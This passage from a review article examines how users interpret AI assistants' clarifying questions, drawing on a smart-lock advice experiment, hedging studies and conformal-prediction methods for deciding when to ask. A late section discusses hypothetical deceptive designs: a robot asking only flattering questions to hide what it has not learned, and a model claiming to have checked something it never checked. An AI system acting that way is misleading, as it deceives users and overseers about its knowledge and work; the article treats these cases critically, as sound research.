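The differences between the last two columns are statistically significant except in the bottom row. When the fault was in a part the assistant hadn't asked about, people accepted the advice and named the fault about as often as people who had answered no questions. So the extra acceptance of faulty advice came almost entirely from faults in the parts the assistant had asked about. Someone who had told the assistant they would fit the lock themselves was more likely to miss the two-week wait for the bracket, but not noticeably more likely to miss that the neighbour's access ran out after a week.

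In this group, parts that the assistant hadn't asked about were twice as likely to be faulty as those it had. Each person saw six parts that the assistant had asked about and three that it hadn't, with one faulty part in each set. This was a reason to check the parts it hadn't asked about more carefully, but it can't explain the result, because nobody told participants which parts were faulty until the end.

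### What a question means once the user has answered it

A question is at first evidence that the assistant lacks some information. If it asks who will fit the lock, it presumably doesn't know. The same question can become evidence that the assistant does know once the user has replied, because the user saw it ask, told it the answer and can see that answer in its advice.

Some extra confidence is justified once the user has answered. Suppose the user thinks the assistant has a 50% chance of guessing their preference about installation and an 80% chance of meeting the deadline. Before the question, the chance that its advice on installation will both match the preference and meet the deadline is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. After the user states the preference, the chance is 1 × 0.8, or 80%, so the user is right to be twice as confident in the advice. But the chance that the assistant will miss the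 deadline is still 20%, so the user has just as much reason as before to check the deadline.

Accepting more advice therefore doesn't by itself show that people misread the questions. Better evidence is that they named fewer faults in the parts the assistant had asked about. They seem to have assumed that the exchange about who would fit the lock settled everything about installation, including the deadline, which neither the question nor the answer had mentioned.

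Zheng and colleagues explain this with the theory of conversational *grounding*, which describes how people use questions, replies and acknowledgements to establish that they understand each other well enough to carry on. They suggest that once an assistant has asked about part of a task and used the answer, that part feels finished and checking it seems redundant. Consistent with this, participants who had answered questions said they had less need to double-check and fewer requirements and preferences to keep track of.

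When a person asks a clarifying question, it is often sensible to assume that they have also considered related matters. A locksmith who asks whether a customer will fit the lock has probably thought about when the parts will arrive, because someone who plans installations for a living usually considers both together. An AI assistant can ask the same question without having checked when the parts will arrive. Users who assume it has checked overestimate what it got from the exchange, much as tutors do when they assume that students know whatever they have been told.

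An answer may not even supply the information the agent lacked. In one case in *PersonaCUABench*, an agent asked which year the user meant. Four simulated users replied 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and all four attempts failed. The agent completed the original request when it didn't ask. A user who saw such an exchange would reasonably think that the agent had at least got the year right.

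### Could the advice simply have suited people better?

People in the two groups also got different advice. The assistant's advice followed their answers on any preference it asked about, and the researchers picked one of the two options at random for the rest. If a participant had a firm preference about each of the three parts, a response would match all three preferences one time in eight without questions and one time in two with them. People who had answered questions therefore had better reason to accept the advice, and they made fewer requests based on their preferences (on 11% of responses, compared with 19%).

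The same problem affects the comparison within the group. A fault in a part the assistant had asked about always came with the option the participant had chosen, while a fault in the other part came with a random option. Some participants might have rejected the second kind because they disliked the option rather than because they had seen the fault.

Direct objections of this sort can explain only a little of the difference. Participants asked for a change because of a preference in 9% of responses with a fault in a part the assistant had asked about, and in 13% of those with a fault elsewhere. That 4-point gap is much smaller than the 17-point gap in how often they accepted the responses. The indirect effect is harder to rule out. People may skim a paragraph that recommends what they wanted and read one that doesn't more closely, and closer reading would uncover more faults regardless of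 what the assistant had asked.

Zheng and colleagues say their data can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting personalised advice, and they think both contributed. Researchers could separate the two by surveying everyone's preferences beforehand, giving everyone advice that fits, and having the assistant question only one group. If that group still missed more faults, the exchange itself would be responsible.

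Even that wouldn't establish what people believed about the assistant. The researchers never asked participants how unsure they thought it was, before or after they answered its questions. The closest question was whether the assistant had understood "which requirements and preferences mattered", so participants couldn't report that they thought it had grasped the preferences but might have forgotten a requirement. People may also have accepted the advice because of what they thought about their own choice. Someone who has just compared two ways of fitting a lock may not want to reconsider, however reliable they think the assistant is.

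To test this directly, researchers could ask users before the assistant's question, after it and again after their reply how likely the advice is to meet the deadline. If people take an answered question as a sign that the whole subject is settled, their estimate should jump after the reply, even though the reply didn't mention the deadline. If the estimate stays level and they still miss the fault, the cause is more likely to be quick reading or attachment to their own choice.

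The decisions were also hypothetical, and people might check the advice more carefully if they really had to live behind a door with no lock. Because all the faulty advice was consistent with the answers participants had given, the experiment can't show how they would react to an assistant that asked for a preference and then ignored it.

### Do questions make people trust the assistant?

In *Is That Clear?*, the groups didn't differ significantly on three general items about trust in the assistant. But 81% of the participants who had answered questions agreed that being asked made them trust the final response more.

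The second result is weaker evidence because it relies on people's own account of what influenced them and has no comparison group. But both results could be true. The general items are about the assistant, while the other item is about a particular piece of advice, and people's confidence in using the advice did rise. A user can reasonably think a response is more likely to suit them without thinking the assistant has become more capable. If users think this way, surveys of general trust could miss the change that leads people to check less.

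Other research doesn't settle whether questions increase trust. Zheng and colleagues cite work by Jung, Ho and colleagues (2026), who found that clarifying questions can increase users' trust and confidence but can also demand more mental effort. In Zheng and colleagues' own experiment, participants didn't find the advice any more or less demanding to evaluate after answering questions, and few thought answering had taken much extra effort. But they only had to choose between two ready-made options, which is easier than composing a reply.

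People may also take a question as a sign of competence. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied assistants that ask people for details about their own health problems. Ten people tried one version that answered immediately and another that first asked questions for several turns. Eight preferred the version that asked questions first. One of them compared the experience to talking to a doctor and felt "a little more confident that it wants to know more". Patients know that a good doctor asks questions before giving a diagnosis because the doctor doesn't yet know what is wrong. This participant seems to have recognized that the assistant lacked information and thought more highly of it for asking.

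In a larger comparison, 130 people discussed a health question with both the standard version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version trained to ask for context, without knowing which was which. The trained version asked a clarifying question in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for the standard one. People found the trained version more helpful and relevant, better at understanding their goals and better tailored to their situation. But when they had to choose one for a future topic, they had no clear preference. As in the smart-lock experiment, people thought better of the conversation they had just had, but not clearly of the assistant in general.

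The two health assistants also looked different. The one that asked questions put them in a separate column from its answer, and this layout may have contributed to its ratings. Sayres and colleagues didn't measure whether the advice was correct, so the study can't show whether any extra confidence in the advice from the assistant that asked questions was justified.

Users may not recognise a clarifying question. In an earlier round of interviews, the assistant asked its questions in the middle or at the end of long answers, and only one person in ten replied to them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions or didn't think they needed to answer them to get relevant advice. One took them as "rhetorical questions to consider". A user who thinks a question is rhetorical assumes that the assistant already has the information it is asking for.

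### Fewer follow-ups can mean different things

After answering the assistant's questions, people in the smart-lock experiment wrote follow-up requests for 40% of responses, compared with 54% in the other group. In the health study, conversations with the assistant that asked questions were longer, averaging 4.5 turns compared with 3.7. Both results can be true because the turns in the health study include replies to the assistant's questions, while Zheng and colleagues counted only what people in the smart-lock experiment wrote after seeing the advice.

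The difference in the health study also depended on the topic. Conversations about the cause of a symptom lasted 5.0 turns with the assistant that asked questions and 3.3 with the standard one. Conversations on other topics, such as diet or treatment, were slightly shorter with the assistant that asked questions (3.4 turns compared with 4.4), though this difference wasn't statistically significant.

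People who ask fewer follow-up questions may still be checking the answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people tended to ask follow-ups when they doubted or disagreed with an answer, and asked fewer when it came with an explanation or sources. According to Zheng and colleagues, explanations in that study made people rely on the model more, whereas sources could help them reject its wrong answers. To tell these effects apart, researchers have to include answers they know to be wrong, as the smart-lock experiment did.

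Questions can also lead people to explore more deeply and search more successfully, as good clarifying questions did in a 2023 study of search engines by Zou and colleagues, cited by Zheng and colleagues. Poor questions got in the way. The likely reason for the contrast with assistants is that search engine users still have to go through the results themselves, whereas an assistant that asks two questions and then presents a finished plan leaves them much less to do.

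### What people expect after seeing a model's answers

Researchers studied what users infer from a model's answers before they looked at what users infer from its questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) had people estimate how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and let them revise the estimate (*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*). They collected 18,972 examples this way, covering 79 kinds of task, from law and mathematics to puzzles.

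For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change how well people expected the other to be answered. They generalised mainly between questions that seemed related. A mistake in chemistry, for example, was likely to affect what they expected on metabolism, but a correct answer about a television sitcom didn't change what they expected on arithmetic. A statistical model fitted to people's responses also predicted that they would revise their estimate more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%).

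These generalisations can fail even between questions that look almost identical. Llama-2 70B, one of the models in the study, correctly identified Claire's position after several football players had swapped places. People who saw this became more confident that it could also identify Alice's position, but it answered that question incorrectly.

To measure how well people's expectations matched what models could do, Vafa and colleagues scored each expectation with the formula

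score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b).

Here b is the probability a person gives to the model being right, and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A person scores well by expecting success when the model succeeds and failure when it fails. The number α sets how much the model's failures count. An α of 1 suits someone who would use the model whenever they were more than 50% sure it was right, and an α of 99 suits someone who would need to be 99% sure.

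At the 50% level, expectations matched GPT-4 best of the eight models, with a scaled score of 0.57 compared with 0.47 for the much smaller Alpaca. At the 99% level, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, compared with 0.392 for Alpaca. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, people can become overconfident in larger models after seeing them do well. However, the margin at the 99% level is very small, and the expectations came from the statistical model of people's judgements, not from people who had used GPT-4. The language models are also several generations old, so the ranking is likely to be more out of date than the findings about how people generalise.

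They suggest an explanation for the smart-lock result. Users may treat an answered question much like a correct answer from the assistant, because once it has used their reply, they have seen it get something right. If they then expect it to succeed at whatever seems closely related, they will expect it to meet the installation deadline but draw no conclusion about the neighbour's access, as Zheng and colleagues found.

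A question can expose a mistake, such as when an assistant asks whether the user wants a keypad after they have said that they need one. If mistakes carry more weight in questions, as they do in answers, one such question could lower the user's opinion of the assistant more than a sensible question raises it. This is a guess, because Vafa and colleagues showed people only answers.

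## How should a system ask so that users read its uncertainty correctly?

When the smart-lock assistant asks whether the user would rather fit the lock themselves or have someone do it, the user learns one thing the assistant doesn't know. They still have to guess why it is asking, which answer it expects and whether it has checked that the parts will arrive within a week. The assistant could say all of this in a few more words, but each addition takes time to read and helps only if it is true.

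### Saying what is settled

The assistant could begin, "I've found a lock with a keypad, and I know you need it within a week." If it never mentions the deadline, the user can't tell whether it has considered the deadline or forgotten it. A robot that asks with motions can likewise show what it has learned in both options. Doing so helped people decide when to stop teaching the dish-stacking arm.

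The best evidence for doing this in words comes from statements rather than questions. In the puzzle game that Poelitz and colleagues studied, the AI player often gave only a vague description of the piece it had placed, or just repeated the person's instruction. The researchers showed recordings of such turns to 210 adults in the UK, who played the person giving instructions. Those who saw the original messages without the board couldn't tell right pieces from wrong ones, accepting 79% of the right pieces and 78% of the wrong ones. When the researchers added about five words identifying exactly which piece the AI had placed, people still accepted 79% of the right pieces but only 57% of the wrong ones. They could now compare the description with the instruction and spot a mismatch.

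An assistant that restates a requirement should give its user a chance to correct it. For example, a user who reads "I know you need the bracket within two weeks" can fix a wrong deadline before the assistant goes any further. Nobody seems to have tested this in clarifying questions, however. An assistant can also repeat the deadline correctly and then recommend a bracket that arrives too late. If it has settled 30 points and mentions only three, the user still has to guess about the other 27.

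### Giving the reason for asking

If users know why a system is asking a question, they can tell whether it lacks knowledge or is making a routine check, such as asking permission to delete files. *Phrasing Questions* (2009), a paper about robots that learn through conversation, argues that a question should make clear the beliefs and intentions behind it.

Matsnev's agent already produces something like a reason for asking. The model rates how incomplete the request is and writes an explanation alongside the rating, with a separate explanation for its planned action. Its instructions set the rating at 0.5 when the user has left open a choice they probably have a preference about. A developer could show users the explanation that accompanies the rating. But the model generates that explanation as it does any other text, so it may not describe what actually produced the rating. The program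 can truthfully report only that the rating reached the threshold for asking.

The evidence that giving reasons for a question helps is indirect. Merker and colleagues' robot learned better when it named the feature it was unsure of, but the researchers didn't ask people what they thought the robot knew.

### Adding a guess and a confidence

The user can't tell from a bare question whether the assistant has no idea or is nearly certain. The assistant could add, "I'd guess that you want to fit it yourself, but I'm not at all sure." A user who agrees can just say yes. But a user who doesn't much care may accept the guess to save trouble, and the assistant will then record a preference the user doesn't have.

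Roboticists have tested whether bystanders answer a robot's questions more accurately if the robot describes its surroundings, its current guess, how uncertain the guess is and what its sensors detect. One combination of these produced the most accurate answers in two experiments, and beat the combination that specialists had expected to work best. But the experiments measured the accuracy of the answers, and people can answer a robot correctly while misjudging what it knows.

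Poelitz and colleagues tested expressions of doubt, or *hedges*, more directly. Some participants saw the precise descriptions with hedges added to some turns. In one version, the researchers knew which pieces were wrong and hedged about half of those. In another, they added a hedge whenever the model's reported probabilities were spread widely enough, as a real system might.

| What participants saw | Accepted right pieces | Accepted wrong pieces | How confident the AI sounded (0–100) |
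|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 86 |
| Message with a precise description | 79% | 57% | 86 |
| Description, with hedges on wrong pieces only | 74% | 36% | 59 |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 57 |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 83 |

When hedges appeared only on wrong pieces, people judged the AI's choices about as well as those who could see the board. The model's own hedges made it sound just as doubtful, but people did not judge its choices significantly better than with the description alone. Of the 42 turns the model hedged, 29 were wrong (69%). About 64% of all the pieces in the study were wrong, so hedging at random would have marked wrong pieces nearly as well.

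Poelitz and colleagues warn that such hedges can do more harm than good. People accepted 49% of the correct pieces that the model had hedged, compared with 87% when the same pieces had only a description. But this comparison is based on 13 turns, and the overall drop in how often people accepted correct pieces wasn't statistically significant. The experiment gives stronger evidence that people respond to a hedge whether or not it is in the right place.

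Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) found that first-person expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but", made people rely less on a model's answers, according to both *Is That Clear?* and Poelitz and colleagues. Whether this lower reliance is an improvement depends on how many of the hedged answers are wrong. Poelitz and colleagues also cite *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) for the point that a system has to communicate even a well-calibrated estimate effectively. They report an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) in which people's decisions to accept a model's responses depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the model's stated confidence.

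Unlike a hedge, a question stops the system before it acts, and the reply can supply the missing information. If the system was already right, asking takes a little of the user's time, whereas hedging may lead the user to undo something correct. But a hedge can express how unsure the system is, which a question alone can't. Using both makes sense if the system's confidence is reliable, but a system whose confidence is little better than chance should ask without stating it.

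### Calibrating when to ask

A designer can also tie a system's questions to a chosen accuracy rate, even when the model's own confidence is unreliable. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) does this with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that replaces a single answer with a set of answers that should contain the right one a chosen percentage of the time. In the paper's program, KnowNo, a robot acts if the set contains one option and asks for help otherwise.

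Suppose someone tells the robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. A language model first proposes up to four actions, and the program adds "an option not listed here". The model then picks the letter of one option, as in a multiple-choice question, and the probability it gives each letter is its confidence in that option. This avoids comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, which depend heavily on sentence length.

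To set the confidence an option needs to be in the set, the designer collects practice scenarios and labels the right option in each. Ren and colleagues used 400. If the designer wants the robot to succeed 85% of the time, the threshold is roughly the 60th lowest of the 400 confidence scores the model gave to the right options. The right option reaches that threshold in about 85% of the practice scenarios, so it should also reach it in about 85% of new scenarios of the same kind. Ren and colleagues set the threshold slightly lower to allow for an unlucky sample.

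The figures below are made up to show the effect of two thresholds.

| Option | Model's confidence | In the set if the threshold is 0.20 | In the set if the threshold is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.50 | Yes | Yes |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.30 | Yes | Yes |
| Put the plastic bowl in the oven | 0.10 | No | Yes |
| Put the metal bowl in the sink | 0.04 | No | No |
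| An option not listed here | 0.06 | No | Yes |

At a threshold of 0.20, the robot asks whether the person means the plastic bowl or the metal one. The question names every option the robot still considers plausible, but the person can't tell from it how unsure the robot is, because the robot would ask the same question with confidences of 0.78 and 0.21. A designer who wants fewer failures has to lower the threshold, and the robot will then ask more often and offer more options even though it is no less sure.

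### What the guarantee means for a user

Ren and colleagues tested the method on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. The robot's plans were right in 87% of scenarios, compared with 62% when it never asked for help. It completed the task in only 76%, because the guarantee covers just the choice of action. The guarantee assumes that the robot has identified the objects correctly and can carry out its plans.

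The 85% guarantee covers all scenarios together, so the robot may be right less than 85% of the time when it acts without asking. The robot asked for help in 67% of scenarios. In 100 scenarios, it would act on its own in 33 and have a wrong plan in 13. If all 13 mistakes came when it didn't ask, 39% of the actions it took on its own would be wrong. If they all came when it asked but left the right option out of its question, none would be. Both cases are compatible with the guarantee. To know how far to trust the robot when it doesn't ask, a user would need a separate figure for those scenarios.

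The guarantee holds on average across scenarios, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that it assumes new scenarios are interchangeable with the practice ones. A robot calibrated in an office kitchen has no guarantee in a home with different bowls until someone collects and labels new examples. Each set took Ren and colleagues one and a half to four hours. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly, but the dish robot's owner picks the wrong motion one time in ten.

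A weaker model doesn't invalidate the guarantee, but it makes the robot ask more. When Ren and colleagues replaced their language model with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E regardless of their content, the robot still met its target but asked for help in 86% of scenarios. Its owner might think their instructions were unclear when the problem was the model's bias towards certain letters.

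Later methods try to remove needless questions. *Introspective Planning* (2024) found that KnowNo asked about unambiguous instructions much more often than its own method did. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) also attributes excessive questions to sets that are too large, and has the model consider what different users might want, such as a left-handed or right-handed person, before it judges the options. Removing needless questions should make each remaining one a better sign of real doubt, but these comparisons measured the robots' behaviour, not what people concluded from it.

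*Conf-Gen* (2026) applies conformal prediction to chatbots. The designer sets a target probability that the chatbot will have asked enough questions to resolve any ambiguity in the user's request before it answers. A higher target means more clarifying questions. A chatbot can meet this standard and still give a wrong answer, so a user who hears that it "asked enough questions" could easily trust the answer too much.

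A system may also act without asking because mistakes are easy to undo. The method in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares the benefit of asking first with the benefit of acting and letting the user correct the result. Agents that used it succeeded more often and asked fewer questions than agents that chose questions for information gain. This saves the user trouble, but it also means that when an agent doesn't ask, the user has less reason to infer that it is certain. Such an agent could tell the user that it made an assumption and how to change it.

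### Saying what remains unchecked

People accept more faulty advice after answering an assistant's questions, mainly when the fault is in something the assistant asked about. To counter this, the assistant could separate the user's preference from the requirement when it replies. For example, if a user chooses to fit a lock themselves, it could say, "I'll look for one you can fit yourself. I still have to check that the bracket will arrive within a week." The user then has a reason to look for a delivery date in the advice.

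No experiment seems to have tested this. It might fail because people skip familiar warnings, and ending every reply with "please check the details" wouldn't tell them which details to check. The system would also need to record what it has checked. A language model that writes "I've checked delivery" without having looked it up would make matters worse. If the assistant can check the delivery date itself, it should do that rather than leave it to the user.

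*Is That Clear?* cites research in which prompts to think more carefully about advice reduced people's overreliance on AI, even though people rated the systems that used them less favourably. A developer who judges such prompts by user satisfaction might therefore remove ones that reduce overreliance.

### A clarifying question rewritten

The assistant's original question was short: "Would you rather fit the lock yourself or have someone do it?" With all four additions, it might become:

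"I've found a lock with a keypad, and I know you need it within a week. Would you rather fit it yourself or have someone do it? I'm asking because the two need different parts. I'd guess you want to fit it yourself, but I'm not at all sure."

After the reply, the assistant would add that it still has to check when the bracket will arrive.

| Design choice | Wording | What tests have shown |
|---|---|---|
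| Say what is settled | "I've found a lock with a keypad, and I know you need it within a week" | Precise statements helped people spot wrong actions, but they weren't part of questions |
| Give the reason | "The two need different parts" | A robot that named the feature it was unsure of learned better, but nobody measured what people thought it knew |
| Add a guess and a confidence | "I'd guess that you want to fit it yourself, but I'm not at all sure" | Hedges helped when they marked mistakes, but not when they followed one model's own uncertainty |
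| Say what remains unchecked | "I still have to check that the bracket will arrive within a week" | Untested |

The new version is about four times as long as the original. The extra length may be worth it for a question about a lock that must be fitted by a certain date, but not for one about which of two colours of notepaper to choose. The guess is the first thing to cut, because the assistant has little evidence for it and the user can answer without it. The deadline should probably stay, since the user can correct it if it is wrong.

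### Is it honest to choose questions for their effect?

People draw conclusions about what a system knows from its questions, whether or not the designer has considered this. A dish robot that asks only the most informative questions can make its owner wrongly think it has learned very little. The main argument for asking questions that reveal what the robot has learned is that the owner will form a belief about the robot anyway, so the designer should try to make that belief accurate.

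The same method could just as easily produce a false belief. The dish robot's combined score rewards questions that make the owner believe the true summary of what the robot has learned. A manufacturer could substitute a flattering summary. Suppose the robot is unsure of both stacking and height, but shows only pairs of motions that stack the plates. The owner would think that only the height was still undecided, and might start using a robot that scatters plates. The owner can't tell from the questions which summary the robot is using, so an independent tester would have to compare the questions with the robot's stored belief.

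Questions can also make a system seem more competent than it is, even when nobody intends them to. Brown University's *Robot uses social feedback to fetch objects intelligently* (2017) describes a robot that asked a very simple question when it wasn't sure which object someone wanted. It understood only the names of objects, but participants thought it could understand phrases like "on the left" and that it might be following their gaze. According to Georgia Tech, when people who had taught the robot Simon rated its questions, 72% thought feature queries such as "Can I pour salt from any height?" were the smartest. A company that wanted its robot to seem clever could have it ask feature queries whether or not the robot needed the answers.

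A question can even mislead users about what a system is willing to do. Jackson and Williams (2018), in *Robot: Asker of Questions and Changer of Norms?*, argue that current dialogue systems can cause robots to accidentally miscommunicate their ethical intentions. For example, if someone tells a robot to break a neighbour's window and it replies "Which one?", they could reasonably think it is willing to. But the robot may only be programmed to resolve ambiguity before it considers whether to obey.

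A system may also ask questions whose answers it doesn't need. A robot that puts a large weight on revealing what it knows may keep asking after it has finished learning, and the owner will assume that it still needs help. It would be more honest for the robot to stop asking and show the owner how it would do the job. A simple rule would be to ask only when at least one plausible answer would change what the system does next, and otherwise to make a statement or give a demonstration. This rule still allows confirmation checks, because the user might say no.

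I would not call it dishonest, on this view, to choose the clearer of two questions that the system needs answered.

 Both questions are sincere, and the user ends up better informed.

### How to test a design

To find out whether users read a system's questions correctly, researchers first have to record what the system knows when it asks. They should measure its uncertainty and log which requirements it has checked.

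They then ask users what they think the system knows, one point at a time. A user might say there is a 90% chance that the assistant has checked the delivery date. If it hasn't, the squared error is 0.9², or 0.81, while a user who said 20% would have an error of 0.04. The lower the average error across users and points for a version of the question, the better people understand the system with that version. Researchers should ask separately how unsure the system seems and how likely it is to be right, because participants in the puzzle study who saw precise descriptions got better at spotting mistakes but didn't think the AI sounded any less confident.

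Researchers can also test what people do by planting faults in the advice and recording who catches them, as *Is That Clear?* did. In that study, 143 of the 180 participants said they always or often compared options and checked details themselves when using AI, yet participants accepted nearly half of the faulty responses. So researchers can't rely on people's own accounts of how carefully they check.

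The test also has to include correct advice, because a design that made people reject everything would catch every fault. Poelitz and colleagues subtract the share of wrong pieces that people accepted from the share of right pieces they accepted, so such a design would score zero. The difference is about 1 percentage point for the original messages, 21 for precise descriptions and 37 for descriptions with hedges on wrong pieces.

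If a design fails, two comparisons can help show why. In the first, researchers put the signals exactly where the system is wrong, as Poelitz and colleagues did with their hedges. If people do well with those signals but badly with the system's own, the system's measure of uncertainty needs improving. If they do badly with both, the problem is probably the wording. The second comparison keeps the messages about equally long, because people may simply read a longer question more carefully.

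When people teach a system, researchers should also record when the teachers stop. Researchers need some lessons in which the robot learns everything and others in which, unknown to the teacher, it can't learn one preference. With a good design, people stop soon after the robot is ready in the first kind of lesson, and in the second they keep teaching or report that something is wrong with it. Counting only how quickly people stop would favour a robot that doesn't show what it hasn't learned.

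Asking people what a system knows can make them check it more carefully, so a study should question one group during the task and let another do the same task without interruption. Habibian and colleagues list measuring a person's understanding of a robot in real time as one of the main open problems in the field. Until someone solves it, researchers will have to combine what the first group believes with what the second group does.
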